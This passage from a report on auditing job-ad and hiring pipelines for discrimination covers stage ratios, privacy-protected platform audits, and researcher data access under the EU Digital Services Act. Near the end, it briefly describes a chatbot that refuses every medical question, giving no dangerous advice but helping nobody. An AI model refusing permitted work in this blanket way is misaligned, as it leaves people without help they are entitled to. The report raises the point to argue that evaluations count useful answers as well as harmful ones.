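| Outside researcher | Total audiences for ads the researcher bought | Bids, predictions, applicants and hires |

Calculating the stage ratios doesn't require anyone to share individual records. The platform can supply the numbers of men and women who were eligible and who saw the ad, and the employer can supply the numbers who applied and were hired. The employer also needs to ask applicants how they heard about the job, so that referrals don't distort the figures. Individual records are necessary only for harder questions, such as whether the women newly reached by a repaired system went on to apply.

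Although totals are easy to share, they are hard to check. For example, the reviewer of Meta's settlement had little means of confirming the totals it received. Imana and colleagues suggest using test ads to strengthen such reviews.

Evaluating the whole pipeline could also make it easier for each owner to blame the others. Measuring every handover reduces this risk, because each owner has to answer for the pass rates at its own stage and for any change it makes. Sometimes a combination of parts causes the harm, as when two filters are each fair to everyone but accept different people. In that case, it makes sense to hold responsible the organization that combined the parts, since it was best placed to test them together. In hiring, that is usually the employer, although an employer can't answer for a delivery system that the platform won't let it inspect.

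### Audits with the platform's help

Platforms often cite users' privacy as a reason not to share data. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose a form of audit that would protect both users' data and the platform's code:

1. The auditor uploads a test ad and lists of users whose demographics the auditor knows, such as volunteers.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user, which is its prediction of how likely that person is to respond. It holds factors such as the time of day constant.
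3. The platform counts how many users in each group fall into each range of scores, adds random noise to the counts and sends them to the auditor.
4. The auditor checks whether the scores differ between groups, for example between qualified men and qualified women.

The noise provides differential privacy, and a number called ε sets how strong the protection is:

Pr(result with the person included) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without the person)

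A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. If ε is 0.1, including one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Privacy losses add up across questions, so the auditor can ask only a limited number about the same people.

Imana and colleagues calculated that, for one measure of fairness in job ads, the noise added to protect privacy would multiply the number of users an audit needs by about 4 under typical conditions and by at most 6.34. An audit that needed 1,000 users without noise would need about 4,000, but it would still be possible. The researchers had not built the system with a platform, so what it would take to run in practice is unknown.

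The auditor would also have to trust the platform to run the audit on the same algorithm it uses for real ads. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating, and they mention the consequences Volkswagen faced for violating emissions rules. But Volkswagen had fitted its cars with software that detected official tests, so its case also shows why an auditor needs independent checks. Platforms can also make honest mistakes, as Facebook did when it gave researchers faulty data through a program called Social Science One, which undermined studies based on that data.

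This proposal would itself be a component audit. It tests relevance scores, so it could detect a model that underestimates women's interest in a job, but not skew caused by retailers bidding more for women. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes a broader system in which researchers could ask privacy-protected questions about outcomes, such as differences in reach between groups, and estimates that a major platform would need 6 to 12 months of engineering work to build it. In another scheme, *P2NIA* (2025), the platform releases a single privacy-protected dataset, and the auditor uses it to test for fairness without querying the platform's model.

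### Researchers' access under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, which at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Under Article 40, researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data. They need approval from a national regulator to get non-public data, such as records of personalized recommendations, as the Weizenbaum Institute explains in a policy paper.

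Researchers can use this access only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, but these include discrimination. Platforms have to publish catalogs of their data, and the European Commission's detailed rules also let researchers request data the catalogs don't list. Records of who saw which job ads could replace some of the guesswork in outside audits.

The process has started slowly. Applications for non-public data opened on October 28, 2025, and a team with two members who had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40 applied that day for data from TikTok. The Irish regulator replied on February 19, 2026 that the application had failed five of seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May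 19, on topics including advertising transparency and AI features, and were still assessing them. The Commission held the roundtable with platforms to help launch the first data requests.

Public data has also been difficult to obtain. The Commission has fined X in a case that partly concerned researchers' access to data, and it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had created barriers for researchers, as Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes.

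Even with full access, researchers would see only the platform's part of the pipeline. The scheme doesn't cover an employer's hiring records. Past delivery records can also show a gap without showing its cause.

### When to audit a single component

Once an evaluation has found an end-to-end gap and located the stage where it arises, a component audit is usually the best way to find the fault. If the gap arises in a resume-ranking tool, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so that other differences between applicants don't obscure the cause. The same test can confirm a repair within hours, whereas hiring results might take months.

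Component audits are also useful before a system goes into use, when there are no outcomes to measure, and after small updates, when a full evaluation would cost too much. Some questions concern only one component, such as whether a test measures skills that the job requires.

The cost of an end-to-end evaluation is easier to justify if it is done in steps. An organization can start with group totals it already has, examine individual stages only if it finds a gap or expects one stage to offset another, and pay for experiments only where the cause is unclear. This resembles the "bottom line" approach in the federal Guidelines but starts with eligible people instead of applicants.

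### Applying the requirements to language models

Most of these requirements also apply to systems built from language models. Developers can map the parts and who owns them, record what passes between the parts, change one part at a time, and retest the whole system after updates. To examine a single training stage, they can compare versions of the model saved before and after it, as in the tests of o3.

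The map is harder to draw for agents that choose their own tools, because the path can differ with every request. Neumann and Singh recommend methods that trace data through the points where components interact, which would let an evaluator reconstruct the path afterward. They also warn that publishing too much detail, such as a system's safety instructions, could help attackers. An auditor may therefore need confidential access to such details.

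The impact ratio still works if the system makes decisions about people, such as approving loans. A customer service chatbot needs a different measure, such as the share of customers whose problem it solves. That share should count everyone who asked for help, including people who gave up. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot, 200 leave before getting an answer, and 700 of the other 800 get a correct one. 87.5% of the chatbot's answers are correct, but it helps only 70% of the customers who contacted it.

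For safety, the outcome might be the number of tasks that end in harm, such as a deleted file or dangerous medical advice. Something like levelling down can happen here too, because a chatbot that refuses every medical question gives no dangerous advice but helps nobody. An evaluator therefore has to count useful answers as well as harmful ones.

Outside researchers may gain better access to data about these systems. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines under the Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who said that the Act has no separate category for AI services and that ChatGPT qualified because it includes search functions. Other language-model services with fewer users or no search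 function may fall outside these rules.
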